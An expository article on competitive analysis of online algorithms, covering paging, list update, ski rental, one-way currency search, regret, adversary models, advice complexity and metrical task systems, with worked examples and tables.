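# Competitive Analysis as a Benchmark for Deployed Agents Facing Unknown Futures

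## Deciding without knowing the future, and ways to keep score

Competitive analysis is a method from theoretical computer science for judging a decision-maker that must act without knowing the future. It compares the decision-maker's result with the result a planner who knew the whole future would have achieved, and takes the worst case over all possible futures. Computer scientists developed it for programs that manage memory and assign jobs to machines, but the definitions fit any agent, human or artificial, that makes a series of choices without knowing what comes next.

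In an *online problem*, the input arrives piece by piece, and each decision is due before the rest of the input is known. Examples include a skier deciding each morning whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last, and a taxi service assigning cars to customers as they call. The standard example is paging. A computer has a small fast memory with room for k blocks of data, called pages, and a large slow memory for everything else. When a program requests a page that is not in the fast memory, a page fault occurs. The computer must then fetch the page and, if the fast memory is full, evict another. The best page to evict depends on which pages the program will request next.

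The problem is easy when the full list of requests is known in advance. Albers (2003) explains in *Online algorithms* that evicting the page whose next request is furthest in the future produces the fewest possible faults on every sequence. That minimum is the *offline optimum*, or OPT, the best result a planner could achieve on the same input if it saw all of it in advance. OPT is one possible *comparator*, the policy or planner whose result is the yardstick for the agent's. Other comparators are less demanding, and much of the dispute over how to score agents is about which comparator to use.

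Judging each policy by its highest possible cost, without a comparator, fails for paging. Roughgarden's *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* shows that for every deterministic policy there is a sequence of requests on which it faults every time, so all of them get the same score, although a clairvoyant policy would fault on at most one request in k. Vaze's *Online Algorithms* considers two futures that begin identically and then diverge. An agent that bets on one may incur a far higher cost than necessary if the other arrives, while an agent that hedges incurs a somewhat higher cost than necessary in both. Measuring that excess requires knowing the necessary cost, which is OPT.

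### The competitive ratio

Write A(σ) for the cost that an online algorithm A pays on an input σ, and OPT(σ) for the offline optimum on that input. The algorithm is *c-competitive* if there is a constant a such that, for every input σ,

A(σ) ≤ c · OPT(σ) + a.

The *competitive ratio* of A is the smallest c for which this holds. A ratio of 1 would mean that not knowing the future makes A's result worse by at most the constant.

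The constant a must not depend on the input. It allows for one-off disadvantages, such as a bad starting position. An online paging rule, for example, may start with different pages in fast memory from the optimal rule, and may then fault several times before the optimal rule faults at all. The constant hardly matters over a long input where faults keep accumulating. Over a short list of possible futures, though, a large enough constant could hide any failure, so it is sensible to set a to zero.

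For rewards, the inequality reverses. The algorithm must earn at least c · OPT(σ) − a on every input σ, and the competitive ratio is the largest such c, a number between 0 and 1. Some writers report 1/c instead, so "1/2-competitive" and "2-competitive" can describe the same guarantee.

### Where the measure came from

The oldest result of this kind is about scheduling. Jobs arrive one at a time, and each must go at once and for good to one of m identical machines. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. A simple rule, List scheduling, gives each job to the machine with the least work so far. Albers (2012), in *Ronald Graham*, sets out the proof that this rule is (2 − 1/m)-competitive, and it takes only a few lines. Let L be the finishing time under the rule and p the length of the last job on the machine that finishes last. When that job arrived, its machine had the least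 work, so every machine was busy until at least L − p. The total work is therefore at least m(L − p) + p, which rearranges to

L ≤ (total work)/m + (1 − 1/m) · p.

No schedule can finish before the average load, (total work)/m, or before its longest job is done. Both terms on the right are therefore at most OPT, and L is at most (2 − 1/m) · OPT. The bound is also exact. If three machines receive six one-hour jobs and then a three-hour job, list scheduling spreads the short jobs evenly and finishes at hour five. A planner who knew about the long job would have kept a machine free for it and finished at hour three.

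In *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, Graham (1966) studied oddities in parallel computing, for example that adding processors can delay the completion of a fixed set of tasks. He compared two runs of the same tasks under different priority lists and proved that, with n processors in both runs, the finishing times differ by a factor of at most 2 − 1/n. He was not writing about unknown futures, and this was only later read as a founding result of online optimization.

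The general method dates from Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*. Their first problem was a list that a program searches from the front, so that reaching the item in place i costs i. The move-to-front rule puts each item at the head of the list once the program has used it. Sleator and Tarjan proved that its cost is within a factor of two of any rival's, even a rival with full knowledge of the requests. The proof counts *inversions*, pairs of items that stand in one order in the move-to-front list and in the opposite order in the rival's list. Suppose the requested item is in place k of the move-to-front list and place i of the rival's, and that x of the items ahead of it in the move-to-front list are behind it in the rival's. The search costs k. Moving the item to the front removes x inversions and creates k − 1 − x new ones. Cost plus change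 in inversions comes to 2(k − x) − 1, and because k − x cannot exceed i, that is less than twice what the rival pays. The number of inversions starts at zero and cannot go negative, so the bound carries over to the whole sequence. (The full proof also deals with insertions, deletions and the rival's own reshuffling.)

This result bore on a disagreement about list rules. If requests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a different rule, transpose, which moves the requested item forward by only one place, needs no more search steps on average in the long run than move-to-front. Experiments by Bentley and McGeoch on real data nevertheless favoured move-to-front. Worst-case analysis favours it too, because when requests alternate between the last two items, transpose keeps swapping them and has to search nearly the whole list each time. Sleator and Tarjan drew the "tentative conclusion"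 that their measure was the more realistic one for list rules. They were more guarded about paging, where the best ratio for a deterministic rule is k, the size of the fast memory, which is a weak guarantee when k is large. The ratio can also fail to distinguish a better rule from a worse one. Boyar, Favrholdt and Larsen (2018), in *Relative Worst-Order Analysis*, point out that the usual rule of evicting the least recently used page has the same ratio k as a crude rule that empties the whole fast memory whenever it fills up, although the crude rule never does better on any sequence and usually does worse.

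The name "competitive analysis" comes from *Competitive snoopy caching* (Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, 1988), which studied multiprocessor machines in which each processor's cache monitors a shared bus. A preliminary version appeared in 1986.

### Regret and expected cost

*Regret* is the agent's total cost minus the comparator's, whereas the competitive ratio divides the first by the second. Two literatures use the term "regret" with different comparators, which causes considerable confusion.

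In decision theory, regret is how much worse an act does than the best act in the true state of the world. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines it relative to a menu of available acts. In each state, regret is the payoff of the best act on the menu minus the payoff of the chosen act. The *minimax regret* rule picks the act whose largest regret across all states is smallest. If the menu includes every possible plan and a state is an entire future, the best act is OPT.

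In learning theory, the comparator is the best fixed action or policy in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which an algorithm has regret at most r over n rounds if no single action, repeated in every round, would have earned more than rn above the algorithm's total payoff. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that letting the comparator use a fixed random mixture of actions would not make it stronger, because some single action always does at least as well as the mixture.

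Both senses of "regret" come from the same idea. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces it to Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared an act with the best one in the given state, and credits John Milnor with the name. James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957. A small example shows how much the two senses now differ. Over a hundred rounds, one action has a loss of 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and the other has the reverse. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin each round has an expected total loss of 50. Repeating either action throughout also gives a loss of 50, so the agent's expected regret in the learning sense is zero. In the other sense it is 50, because a planner who knew the pattern would have had no loss. Here, "regret" alone has the learning sense, and "difference from the optimum" covers the other.

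In most competitive analysis, the agent sees the current request or cost before it acts, an advantage known as one-step *lookahead*, whereas in most regret analysis it acts first and learns the cost afterwards. A competitive ratio and a regret bound may therefore describe agents with different information.

*Average-case evaluation* requires a probability distribution over futures and scores a policy by its expected cost under that distribution, without using a comparator.

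### Two policies and two futures

These measures can rank the same policies differently. Suppose an agent must choose between policies X and Y, and only two futures are possible, so the additive constant is zero.

| | Cost in future 1 | Cost in future 2 | Worst ratio to OPT | Worst difference from OPT | Expected cost, future 1 at 0.9 | Expected cost, future 1 at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
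| OPT | 1 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| X | 2 | 150 | 2 | 50 | 16.8 | 135.2 |
| Y | 30 | 105 | 30 | 29 | 37.5 | 97.5 |

X is far better by worst ratio, 2 against 30, but Y is better by worst difference from the optimum, 29 against 50. The ratio gives more weight to surplus when the optimum is small, so Y's 29 surplus units in future 1, where the optimum is 1, count for much more than X's 50 in future 2. That weighting is hard to defend if the units are pounds from a single budget, but easier to accept if futures differ in scale for reasons outside the agent's control and the goal is to be roughly efficient in each.

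Y also does better on regret in the learning sense, with X and Y as the only fixed policies. X is 45 worse than Y in future 2, but Y is only 28 worse than X in future 1.

Whether X or Y has the lower expected cost depends on the probability of future 1. If that probability is 0.9, X's expected cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 150 = 16.8 and Y's is 37.5. If it is 0.1, X's is 135.2 and Y's is 97.5. The expected costs are equal at a probability of about 0.62, so someone who is confident that the probability is well above or below that has little need of the other measures. Expected difference from the optimum gives the same ranking as expected cost, because OPT's expected cost doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

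A worst-case rule can still perform reasonably well on average. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports a test with two scenarios and three possible decisions, with all six costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the decision with the lowest worst-case cost gave an average cost of 0.343, while choosing the one with the lowest worst-case difference from the optimum gave 0.329. The lowest attainable average is 0.325, achieved by a planner who knows that the scenarios are equally likely and minimises expected cost. However, unstructured random costs are an easy test, and this one includes nothing like the lopsided futures in the table.

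### Who chooses the future?

A guarantee "for every input" is easiest to picture as a game against an *adversary*, an imagined opponent who picks the input to make the agent look as bad as possible. If the agent is deterministic, it makes no difference when the adversary picks, because the adversary can predict every move from the start. The timing can matter if the agent makes some of its choices at random. Its cost is then an expected value, averaged over the agent's own random choices, with no assumption about how likely any future is.

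Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguish three adversaries:

- An *oblivious* adversary knows the agent's program, including the odds it uses, but must write down the whole input before the first coin falls. It pays the offline optimum for that input.
- An *adaptive online* adversary watches the agent's moves and chooses each request accordingly, but has to serve its own requests as it goes along, before it sees the agent's next move.
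- An *adaptive offline* adversary also watches and reacts, and settles its own bill only at the end, at the optimal price for the sequence it has built.

In paging, the benefit of randomization depends on what the adversary can see. Suppose fast memory holds k pages and k + 1 are in use, so one is always missing. An adversary that can tell which one will request it every time. Random eviction hides the missing page from an oblivious adversary. The Marking algorithm marks each page on request, evicts a random unmarked page when it needs room, and clears all marks when a fault occurs and every page in fast memory is marked. Against an oblivious adversary, its ratio is at most 2Hₖ, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows logarithmically with k. For k = 100, this bound is about 10, while no deterministic rule can have a ratio below 100. An adaptive adversary sees which page was evicted and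 can request it immediately, so even against the adaptive online kind, no randomized paging rule has a ratio below k.

Randomness never improves the best achievable ratio against the adaptive offline adversary, in paging or in any other problem of this form. Ben-David and colleagues model the problem as a game between a requester and an answerer. If the requester had a strategy that pushed every deterministic algorithm above the ratio c, the same strategy would defeat every random mixture of those algorithms. So if some randomized algorithm achieves c, the requester has no such strategy, and the answerer can always reply so that the requester doesn't win. Those replies make up a deterministic algorithm with ratio c. The proof shows that this algorithm exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. A companion theorem limits the gain from randomness against the adaptive online adversary, where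 a randomized ratio of c implies a deterministic ratio of at most c². Both theorems concern a single decision-maker. *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) shows that the first can fail when several processors have to act in a distributed system.

The right adversary depends on where the inputs come from. Weather does not react to a power company's purchases, so an oblivious adversary is pessimistic enough. A trading program faces counterparties who study its orders, so a guarantee that holds only against an oblivious adversary may be of little use. The offline optimum is also a stranger benchmark here than it seems, because it is the best response to a sequence of events that the agent's own actions helped cause.

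## The case for comparison with an all-knowing planner

No agent can expect to match a planner who knows the whole future. One argument for still using that planner's result, the offline optimum, as the standard is that the alternatives need knowledge the agent often lacks. Average-case evaluation, for instance, needs a probability for every future. Goodrich's *Foundations for Algorithms with Predictions* gives the example of a skier who goes only when friends propose a trip. The friends may give up the hobby at any time, and the skier has no basis for estimating the chance of another invitation. A competitive ratio doesn't need that estimate. Lecture notes from the University of Bonn, *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (2020), point out that the method makes essentially no assumptions about the input that could turn out to be wrong.

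The comparison also accounts for hard futures. Lecture notes from MIT give the example of a stock market that only goes down, where every investor loses money. An investor judged against a fixed profit target would fail in such a market. The planner does badly there too, so the ratio penalizes the investor only for losses that foresight would have prevented.

Lecture notes from PUC-Rio equate the difference between the agent's cost and OPT with the value of perfect information, the most the agent should have been willing to pay for complete knowledge of the future. If the agent's cost was 10 and OPT was 5, that knowledge was worth 5. A competitive ratio limits this value in advance. If the additive constant is zero, an agent with ratio c could never have saved more than a fraction 1 − 1/c of its cost by knowing the future, which is half when c = 2.

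Finally, the bound holds on every input the model allows, which suits software whose designers don't know where people will use it. Roughgarden argues that any good worst-case guarantee spares users from working out which inputs their application will produce, so it is especially useful for general-purpose tools such as a programming language's default sorting routine.

### Ski rental

Renting skis costs 1 a day, and buying them costs B. Let D be the number of days the skier ends up skiing. A planner who knew D would rent every day if D < B and buy on the first day otherwise, so the planner's cost is OPT = min(D, B).

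All that the skier learns each morning is that the season is not over yet. A deterministic rule therefore comes down to a single number k: rent for the first k days, then buy if there is another day. The rule costs D if D ≤ k, and k + B if D > k. Its worst season ends on the day of the purchase, when D = k + 1. The skier has then paid for k rentals and a pair of skis that will never be used again, and a longer season could only raise OPT. The worst ratio is therefore

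(k + B) / min(k + 1, B).

For k = B − 1, the ratio is (2B − 1)/B, or 2 − 1/B. If the skier waits longer, the denominator stays at B while the numerator is at least 2B, so the ratio is at least 2. If the skier buys sooner, the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/(k + 1), which is also at least 2 because k + 1 is at most B − 1. A skier who never buys has no finite ratio, since the rent grows without limit while OPT stays at B. So k = B − 1 is the only threshold with a ratio below 2. The table shows the figures for B = 10.

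| Days of renting before buying (k) | Worst season | Skier pays | Planner pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 9 days | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 days | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11 days | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 21 days | 30 | 10 | 3 |

The additive constant has to be zero here, because OPT never grows beyond B.

An adversary who knows k can pick the season length on which the rule does worst. Choosing k at random makes this harder. In Goodrich's example, again with B = 10, the skier tosses a coin to choose between k = 7 and k = 9. For seasons of up to 7 days, the skier only rents, as the planner does. The expected cost is (17 + 8)/2 = 12.5 for an 8-day season, a ratio of about 1.56, and 13 for a 9-day season, a ratio of about 1.44. From 10 days on, the expected cost is (17 + 19)/2 = 18 against the planner's 10. The worst ratio is 1.8,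 which is lower than the 1.9 of the best fixed threshold, even though k = 7 on its own has a worst ratio of 2.125.

Spreading the purchase over more days helps further. Let q(i) be the probability of buying on day i, for i from 1 to B, and choose these probabilities so that the expected cost is exactly c times OPT however long the season lasts. Each extra day up to day B raises OPT by 1, so it must raise the expected cost by c. An extra day i costs the skier B with probability q(i), if that is the day of purchase, and 1 if the skier is still renting. This gives

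B · q(i) + [q(i + 1) + … + q(B)] = c.

Comparing the equations for neighbouring days shows that q(i) = (1 − 1/B) · q(i + 1), so the chance of buying rises by the same factor every day. On day B, the equation reduces to q(B) = c/B. Since the probabilities must add up to 1,

c = 1 / (1 − (1 − 1/B)^B).

For B = 10, c is about 1.54. As B grows, (1 − 1/B)^B approaches 1/e, and c approaches e/(e − 1), about 1.58. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives e/(e − 1) as the best possible ratio for a randomized rule without forecasts, and 2 for a deterministic one.

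In *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, Karlin, Manasse and McGeoch obtained ratios approaching the same limit for two problems in computer systems. In one, a process waiting for a resource must decide how long to keep checking before it gives up the processor, which carries a fixed overhead. As in ski rental, the adversary doesn't see the coin tosses.

### One-way search

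The best ratio for ski rental stays below 2 however expensive the skis are. In other problems, the best ratio depends on how widely the inputs can vary. Suppose a trader has to change a sum of money into another currency in a single transaction. Each day the trader sees a new exchange rate and either accepts it or lets it pass for good. A trader who has accepted nothing by the last day must take that day's rate. The trader knows only that every rate will lie between m and M.

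A simple policy is to set a *reservation price* p and accept the first price that reaches it. In *A Comparison of Performance Measures via Online Search*, Boyar, Larsen and Maiti (2011) work out the ratio of the planner's price to the trader's in two cases. If no price reaches p, the planner may get almost p while the trader is left with m on the last day, so the ratio can be nearly p/m. If some price does reach p, the trader gets at least p and the planner at most M, so the ratio is at most M/p. Raising p makes the first case worse and the second better, so the best p makes the two bounds equal. This gives p = √(mM) and a ratio of √(M/m).

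With prices between 20 and 500, the reservation price is 100 and the ratio is 5. The trader might accept 100 and then see the price climb to 500, or might refuse 99 and end up with 20. A reservation price of 260, halfway between the bounds, would protect the trader much less, because they could refuse 259 and end up with 20, a ratio of almost 13.

No deterministic rule has a better ratio. Suppose the first price is √(mM). If the trader accepts it, the next price is M, and if the trader refuses it, every later price is m. In both cases, the planner gets √(M/m) times as much as the trader.

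Randomization helps here too, and it helps more than in ski rental when the price range is wide. If the trader draws the reservation price at random from m, 2m, 4m and so on, the expected ratio is about log₂(M/m). When M is 1,024 times m, this ratio is about 10, while the best deterministic rule has a ratio of 32. *Advice Complexity of the Online Search Problem* (Clemente, Hromkovič and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound of half that logarithm, so no randomized rule could get below 5 in this example.

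Without bounds on the price, no trading rule can guarantee a finite ratio. Suppose a trader claims a ratio of 1,000, and the first price is 1. If the trader accepts, the next price is 2,000. If the trader refuses, the price drops to 0.0005 and stays there. Either way the planner gets 2,000 times as much as the trader, and the same construction works against any other claimed ratio. Knowing only one bound doesn't help. If the trader knows that prices never fall below 1, the first price can be 2,000, and the next can be 4,000,000 if the trader accepts or 1 if the trader refuses. Randomization doesn't help either, because the lower bound on the ratio for randomized rules grows without limit as the price range widens.

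Competitive analysis needs no probabilities, but it does assume a list of what can happen, and that list can be wrong. A trader who trusts a floor of 20 and refuses 99 may see the price fall to 2, which makes the ratio almost 50 instead of 5. The trader can guard against this by setting very wide bounds, but the guarantee is then much weaker.

### Limits that come from missing information

The proofs that no rule can do better all work the same way. They describe two futures that are identical up to the moment of decision but call for different decisions. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent tell them apart, because everything it has observed is the same in both.

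The planner's advantage in these problems also doesn't come from hard calculation. In ski rental, it only has to compare D with B, and in one-way search, it only has to find the highest number on a list. Competitive analysis does allow the planner unlimited computing power, which matters in some problems. The best schedule for a set of jobs is hard to compute even when the whole list is available, so a scheduler with a slow computer may fall short of OPT partly for that reason. A faster computer could remove that part of the shortfall, but not the part that comes from not knowing which jobs will arrive.

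The benefit of randomization fits this explanation. According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, a major conjecture about ordinary computation implies that random choices add no real power, whereas in online problems they provably do. Tossing a coin helps the skier because it hides the day of purchase from whoever chooses the length of the season, not because it makes the skier better at computing.

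Clemente and colleagues measured how much information is missing in one-way search. They gave the trader b bits of advice from a source that has seen every price and always tells the truth. With that advice, the best possible ratio is exactly

(M/m)^(1/(2^b + 1)),

as long as b is less than log₂ n, where n is the number of days. With prices between 20 and 500, the ratio is 5 without advice, about 2.9 with one bit, 1.9 with two and 1.4 with three.

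The trader prepares two reservation prices, about 58 and 171, which divide the range from 20 to 500 into three parts with equal ratios. The adviser knows the highest price that will occur and uses one bit to tell the trader which reservation price to use. If the peak is below 58, the trader gets at least 20. If it is between 58 and 171, the trader uses the lower reservation price and gets at least 58. If it is 171 or more, the trader uses the higher one and gets at least 171. In each case, the planner gets at most about 2.9 times as much as the trader.

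The proof that one bit can't do more treats the advice as a choice between two deterministic rules. The adversary first offers 58. If neither rule accepts, all later prices are 20. Otherwise the adversary offers 171, and if neither rule accepts that, all later prices are 20. If one rule accepts 58 and the other 171, the next price is 500. In each case, the planner gets about 2.9 times the price that the better rule gets. To match the planner exactly over n days, the trader needs at least log₂ n bits, enough to name the best day. For 1,024 days, that is only 10 bits.

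A more capable agent can therefore beat these limits only by knowing more about the future. It may well know more, since a good analyst can extract forecasts from data that others ignore. But an agent that uses such forecasts is solving a different problem from the one stated, and its forecasts, unlike the advice in this model, can be wrong.

### The competitive ratio as a model of rationality

So far, the competitive ratio has been a way for an outsider to score an agent. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) also uses it to model what a rational agent is trying to maximize. The agent must decide how long to stay with an uncertain project, such as a new business, before giving up. The model first appeared in *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025).

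The agent has T periods. A stable option yields 1 per period. An ambitious option yields nothing for its first θ periods, and then its yield per period grows steadily at rate α. The agent knows T and has a guess about α, but does not know θ and assigns no probabilities to it. Switching back and forth has no advantage, because working on the ambitious option first can only make its returns come sooner. The agent therefore only has to choose the time s at which to give up on the ambitious option if it has yielded nothing.

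There are two ways to regret that choice. The ambitious option might never pay. In that case the planner takes the stable option throughout and earns T, the agent earns T − s, and the agent's share of the optimum is (T − s)/T. Alternatively, the payoff might begin just after the agent gives up. The planner then earns α(T − s)²/2, and the agent's share is 2/(α(T − s)). Staying longer lowers the first share and raises the second, and the worse of the two is as good as possible when they are equal. That happens at

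s = T − √(2T/α).

With T = 50 and α = 1, the agent tries for 40 periods and then settles for the stable option. It is guaranteed at least a fifth of what the planner would have earned.

An agent that maximizes expected reward may behave quite differently. After 40 fruitless periods, the stable option is worth 10 over the remaining time, and a payoff beginning at once would be worth 50. A chance of about 2.5% that the payoff begins in the next period is enough to justify waiting one more period. An agent that thinks success impossible would never have started. The ratio-maximizing agent stops at 40 because, from then on, even success would earn less than the 50 it could have had by taking the stable option from the start. Its stopping point depends on rewards it has already given up, which the other agent ignores. Ravichandran calls these two models of rationality backward-looking and forward-looking,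 respectively.

Ravichandran uses the model to study grit, building on the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul, who hold that a gritty person can rationally require stronger evidence of failure before giving up. In one version of the model, grit is a higher guess for α, which makes the agent stay longer. The table applies the formula to three agents with T = 50 and a true α of 1.

| Payoff begins after | Guess 0.25 (gives up after 30) | Guess 1 (gives up after 40) | Guess 4 (gives up after 45) |
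|---|---|---|---|
| 20 periods | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 35 periods | 20 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 42 periods | 20 | 10 | 32 |
| 48 periods | 20 | 10 | 5 |

If the payoff begins after 42 periods, the agent with the correct guess earns less than both of the others. The pessimist does better by luck, because it quit early expecting small rewards, when the actual problem was that the rewards came late.

In another version, unsuccessful effort costs 1 per period and the agent cannot go into debt, so it must spend half its time on the stable option to pay for its attempts at the ambitious one. With T = 50 and α = 1, it still gives up after 40 periods, but it has spent only 20 of them on the ambitious option. If someone else covers the cost, it can spend all 40 on the ambitious option, and it earns the same 10 afterwards if the attempt fails. Ravichandran concludes that financial support extends exploration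 without reducing what the agent earns after a failed attempt, while extra grit extends exploration but reduces those earnings.

The model shows that an agent can rationally reach a definite decision without assigning probabilities to θ. However, the decision depends heavily on α, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the guess for α. Ravichandran also acknowledges that people rarely, if ever, reason by maximizing either a competitive ratio or an expected reward.

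### Is the ratio too pessimistic?

The usual objection to competitive analysis is that it assumes an adversary who is seldom present. Roughgarden says that worst-case analysis in effect uses a "Murphy's Law" model of data, in which whatever can go wrong for the chosen algorithm does. He considers this a rather paranoid way to think about problems outside security applications. Worst-case analysis can also rank algorithms badly, and paging is the standard example.

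Two common eviction rules are least-recently-used (LRU) and first-in-first-out (FIFO), which evicts the page that has been in fast memory longest. Both have a competitive ratio of k, the number of pages that fit in fast memory. Divide the requests into phases, each as long as possible without involving more than k different pages. Under either rule, a page that enters fast memory during a phase stays there until the phase ends, so there are at most k faults per phase. The planner must fault at least once between the second request of a phase and the first request of the next. Just after the first request of a phase, its fast memory contains that page and at most k − 1 others, but the requests in this span include k different pages other than that first one. So neither rule has a ratio above k, which is the lowest possible for a deterministic rule.

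In practice, LRU usually causes fewer faults than FIFO because programs tend to return to pages they have used recently, a pattern known as *locality of reference*. The competitive ratio doesn't reflect this advantage, because the inputs that determine the ratio need not have this pattern.

Useful information about the future doesn't always improve the ratio. Suppose LRU is given the next ℓ requests and avoids evicting any page among them. This helps considerably in practice, but the ratio is still k, because the adversary can repeat each request ℓ extra times so that the agent is shown only copies of the current page. An agent therefore needs to know more about the future to beat the limit, but knowing more is not always enough.

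One reply is to keep worst-case analysis but compare two online algorithms with each other instead of with the planner, as *relative worst-order analysis* does. It tests both algorithms on the same collection of requests, arranged for each algorithm in the order that is worst for it. If one algorithm does at least as well as the other on every collection, the ratio of their costs shows how much better it can be.

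Unlike the competitive ratio, the method separates LRU from the crude rule that empties the whole fast memory. With k = 3, the crude rule faults on all 6s requests when the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 is repeated s times. The worst order of these requests for LRU starts with s repetitions of the cycle 2, 3, 4, 1 and ends with the remaining requests for pages 2 and 3. LRU faults on every request in the cycles but only twice after that, for a total of 4s + 2 faults. For large s, the crude rule therefore has about 1.5 times as many faults. In their survey of the method, Boyar and colleagues give the general ratio as 2k/(k + 1), which approaches 2 as k grows.

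Relative worst-order analysis also accounts for the value of seeing ahead. Under this measure, LRU that can see the next ℓ requests is better than plain LRU by a factor of ℓ + 1, up to a maximum of k. The method has also helped produce a better algorithm, Retrospective LRU, which tracks which pages the planner would have held, given the requests so far, and uses this to decide what to evict. Its competitive ratio is k + 1, slightly worse than LRU's, but it does better than LRU under relative worst-order analysis, and in experiments it had consistently, if only slightly, fewer faults.

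Relative worst-order analysis, however, rates LRU and FIFO equal, as the competitive ratio does, unless the inputs are restricted. An *access graph* restricts them by linking each page to those that a program may request immediately after it, so that the analysis considers only sequences that follow the links. When the graph is a path or a cycle, relative worst-order analysis rates LRU strictly better than FIFO. LRU's competitive ratio is also at least as good as FIFO's on every access graph and strictly better on some. For this pair, then, describing the likely inputs helps more to distinguish the algorithms than changing the measure does.

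Relative worst-order analysis also leaves some choices open. When Boyar and colleagues applied it to the choice of a reservation price in one-way search, with prices between 20 and 500, the different reservation prices were incomparable, although there was some indication that 100 was best. The best reservation price was 100 under the competitive ratio and 260 under a measure based on the worst difference. Under a measure based on averages over very long price sequences, it was best to hold out for 500, since every price eventually appears if the sequence is long enough.

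Comparing two algorithms also can't show how far either falls short of what was possible. To measure that gap, an analyst needs the planner or some other comparator that doesn't depend on which algorithms are being compared.

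## What can be guaranteed when changing course has a price

The skier buys skis once, and the currency trader makes a single trade. Many agents can change course again and again but have to pay each time, such as a firm that moves its stock between depots. The general model for such problems is the *metrical task system*, which Borodin, Linial and Saks, in *An Optimal On-Line Algorithm for Metrical Task System*, proposed because almost all dynamic systems have to act before the effects of their actions are clear. The model has these parts:

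- There are N states, and the agent is always in one of them.
- Every pair of states has a distance, which the agent pays whenever it moves from one to the other. The distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state is never cheaper than the direct move.
- Each step brings a list of costs, one for each state.

At each step, the agent sees the full list of costs, decides whether to move, and then incurs the cost of any move plus the listed cost of the state it has chosen. This one-step lookahead is essential if costs have no upper limit. Without it, an adversary could put an arbitrarily large cost on the state a deterministic agent is in while the planner waits in another state, so no finite ratio could be guaranteed.

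Paging fits the model. A state is a set of pages in fast memory, and a request puts an infinite cost on every state that lacks the requested page.

### Two depots

Suppose a firm can operate from depot A or depot B. It starts at A, and moving between the depots costs 10. Each day, each depot costs either 0 or 1 to run.

One simple policy is to move to whichever depot is cheaper that day. Suppose A costs 1 on odd days, B costs 1 on even days, and each is free otherwise. The firm then moves every day at 10 per move and pays 1,000 over 100 days. Staying at A would have cost 50, which is the offline optimum, so the ratio is 20. If each move cost 100, the ratio would be 200.

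Never moving is no safer. If A costs 1 every day and B costs nothing, a firm that stays at A pays 1,000 over 1,000 days, while a planner moves to B on the first day and pays 10. The ratio of the firm's cost to the planner's grows for as long as the pattern lasts.

A better policy is to stay until the current depot has cost some amount x since the firm arrived, and then move. An adversary can respond by making the occupied depot cost 1 every day. Each round trip then costs the firm 2x + 20. A planner can pay x by staying in one depot throughout, or 20 by always being in the other depot from the firm, so the ratio is

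(2x + 20) / min(x, 20).

This is 4 for x = 10, 3 for x = 20 and 5 for x = 40. The best x is 20, twice the price of a move. The skier waits only until the rent is about equal to the price of skis, because skiing is free after that. The firm has to wait longer because its new depot may become expensive too, and then the firm will have to pay to move back.

This policy still ignores the other depot's costs. When expensive days alternate between the depots, it leaves A after paying 20, although B has been just as expensive.

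### The work function

The *work function* corrects this by assigning each state s a value w(s), the lowest cost at which a planner could have handled everything so far and ended in s. The agent can calculate it at any time because it depends only on the past.

For the two depots, w(A) starts at 0 and w(B) at 10. Each day, the firm adds each depot's cost for that day to its value. If one value then exceeds the other by more than 10, the firm reduces it to the other value plus 10, since the planner could have spent the day at the other depot and moved afterwards.

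The *work function algorithm* chooses the state s that minimizes w(s) plus the distance from the agent's current state. If A costs 1 every day, w(A) rises from 0 to 20 while w(B) stays at 10. The sum is then 20 for both states, and the firm breaks the tie by moving. It pays 30 in total, 20 in running costs and 10 for the move, which is three times the planner's 10. When expensive days alternate, w(A) and w(B) rise together, so the firm stays at A and pays 50, as the planner does.

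Under the algorithm, the firm therefore leaves A only when the record shows that even a planner who had to finish at A would have done as well to wait at B and come back at the end. A few bad days at A are not enough evidence for a move, and neither is a long run of them if B was just as bad.

### The number of states

The best competitive ratio a deterministic agent can guarantee with N states is exactly 2N − 1, whatever the distances between the states. Bubeck, Coester and Rabani (2022), in *The Randomized k-Server Conjecture Is False!*, credit this result to Borodin and colleagues.

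The proof that no agent can do better uses an adversary that, at every step, puts a tiny cost on the agent's current state. The proof compares the agent with 2N − 1 planners, one in the agent's state and two in each of the others. Whenever the agent moves from state i to state j, one of the two planners in j moves to i, which again leaves one planner with the agent and two in every other state. The planners' combined moving costs equal the agent's, and so do their combined running costs, because exactly one planner shares the agent's state. (An agent can avoid a cost by moving just in time, but the costs are so small that this makes little difference.) Apart from the fixed cost of reaching their starting positions, then, at least one planner's total cost is at most 1/(2N − 1) of the agent's.

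The ratio is 3 for two states, 19 for ten and 1,999 for a thousand. An agent with ten independent on/off settings has 1,024 configurations and a ratio of 2,047. A guarantee that the agent's cost will be at most 2,047 times the optimum is of little use to anyone choosing an agent. The ratio is so high because the model allows any list of costs, including one that penalizes only the agent's current configuration. If similar configurations have similar costs, a better guarantee may be possible, but the analyst has to build that similarity into the model.

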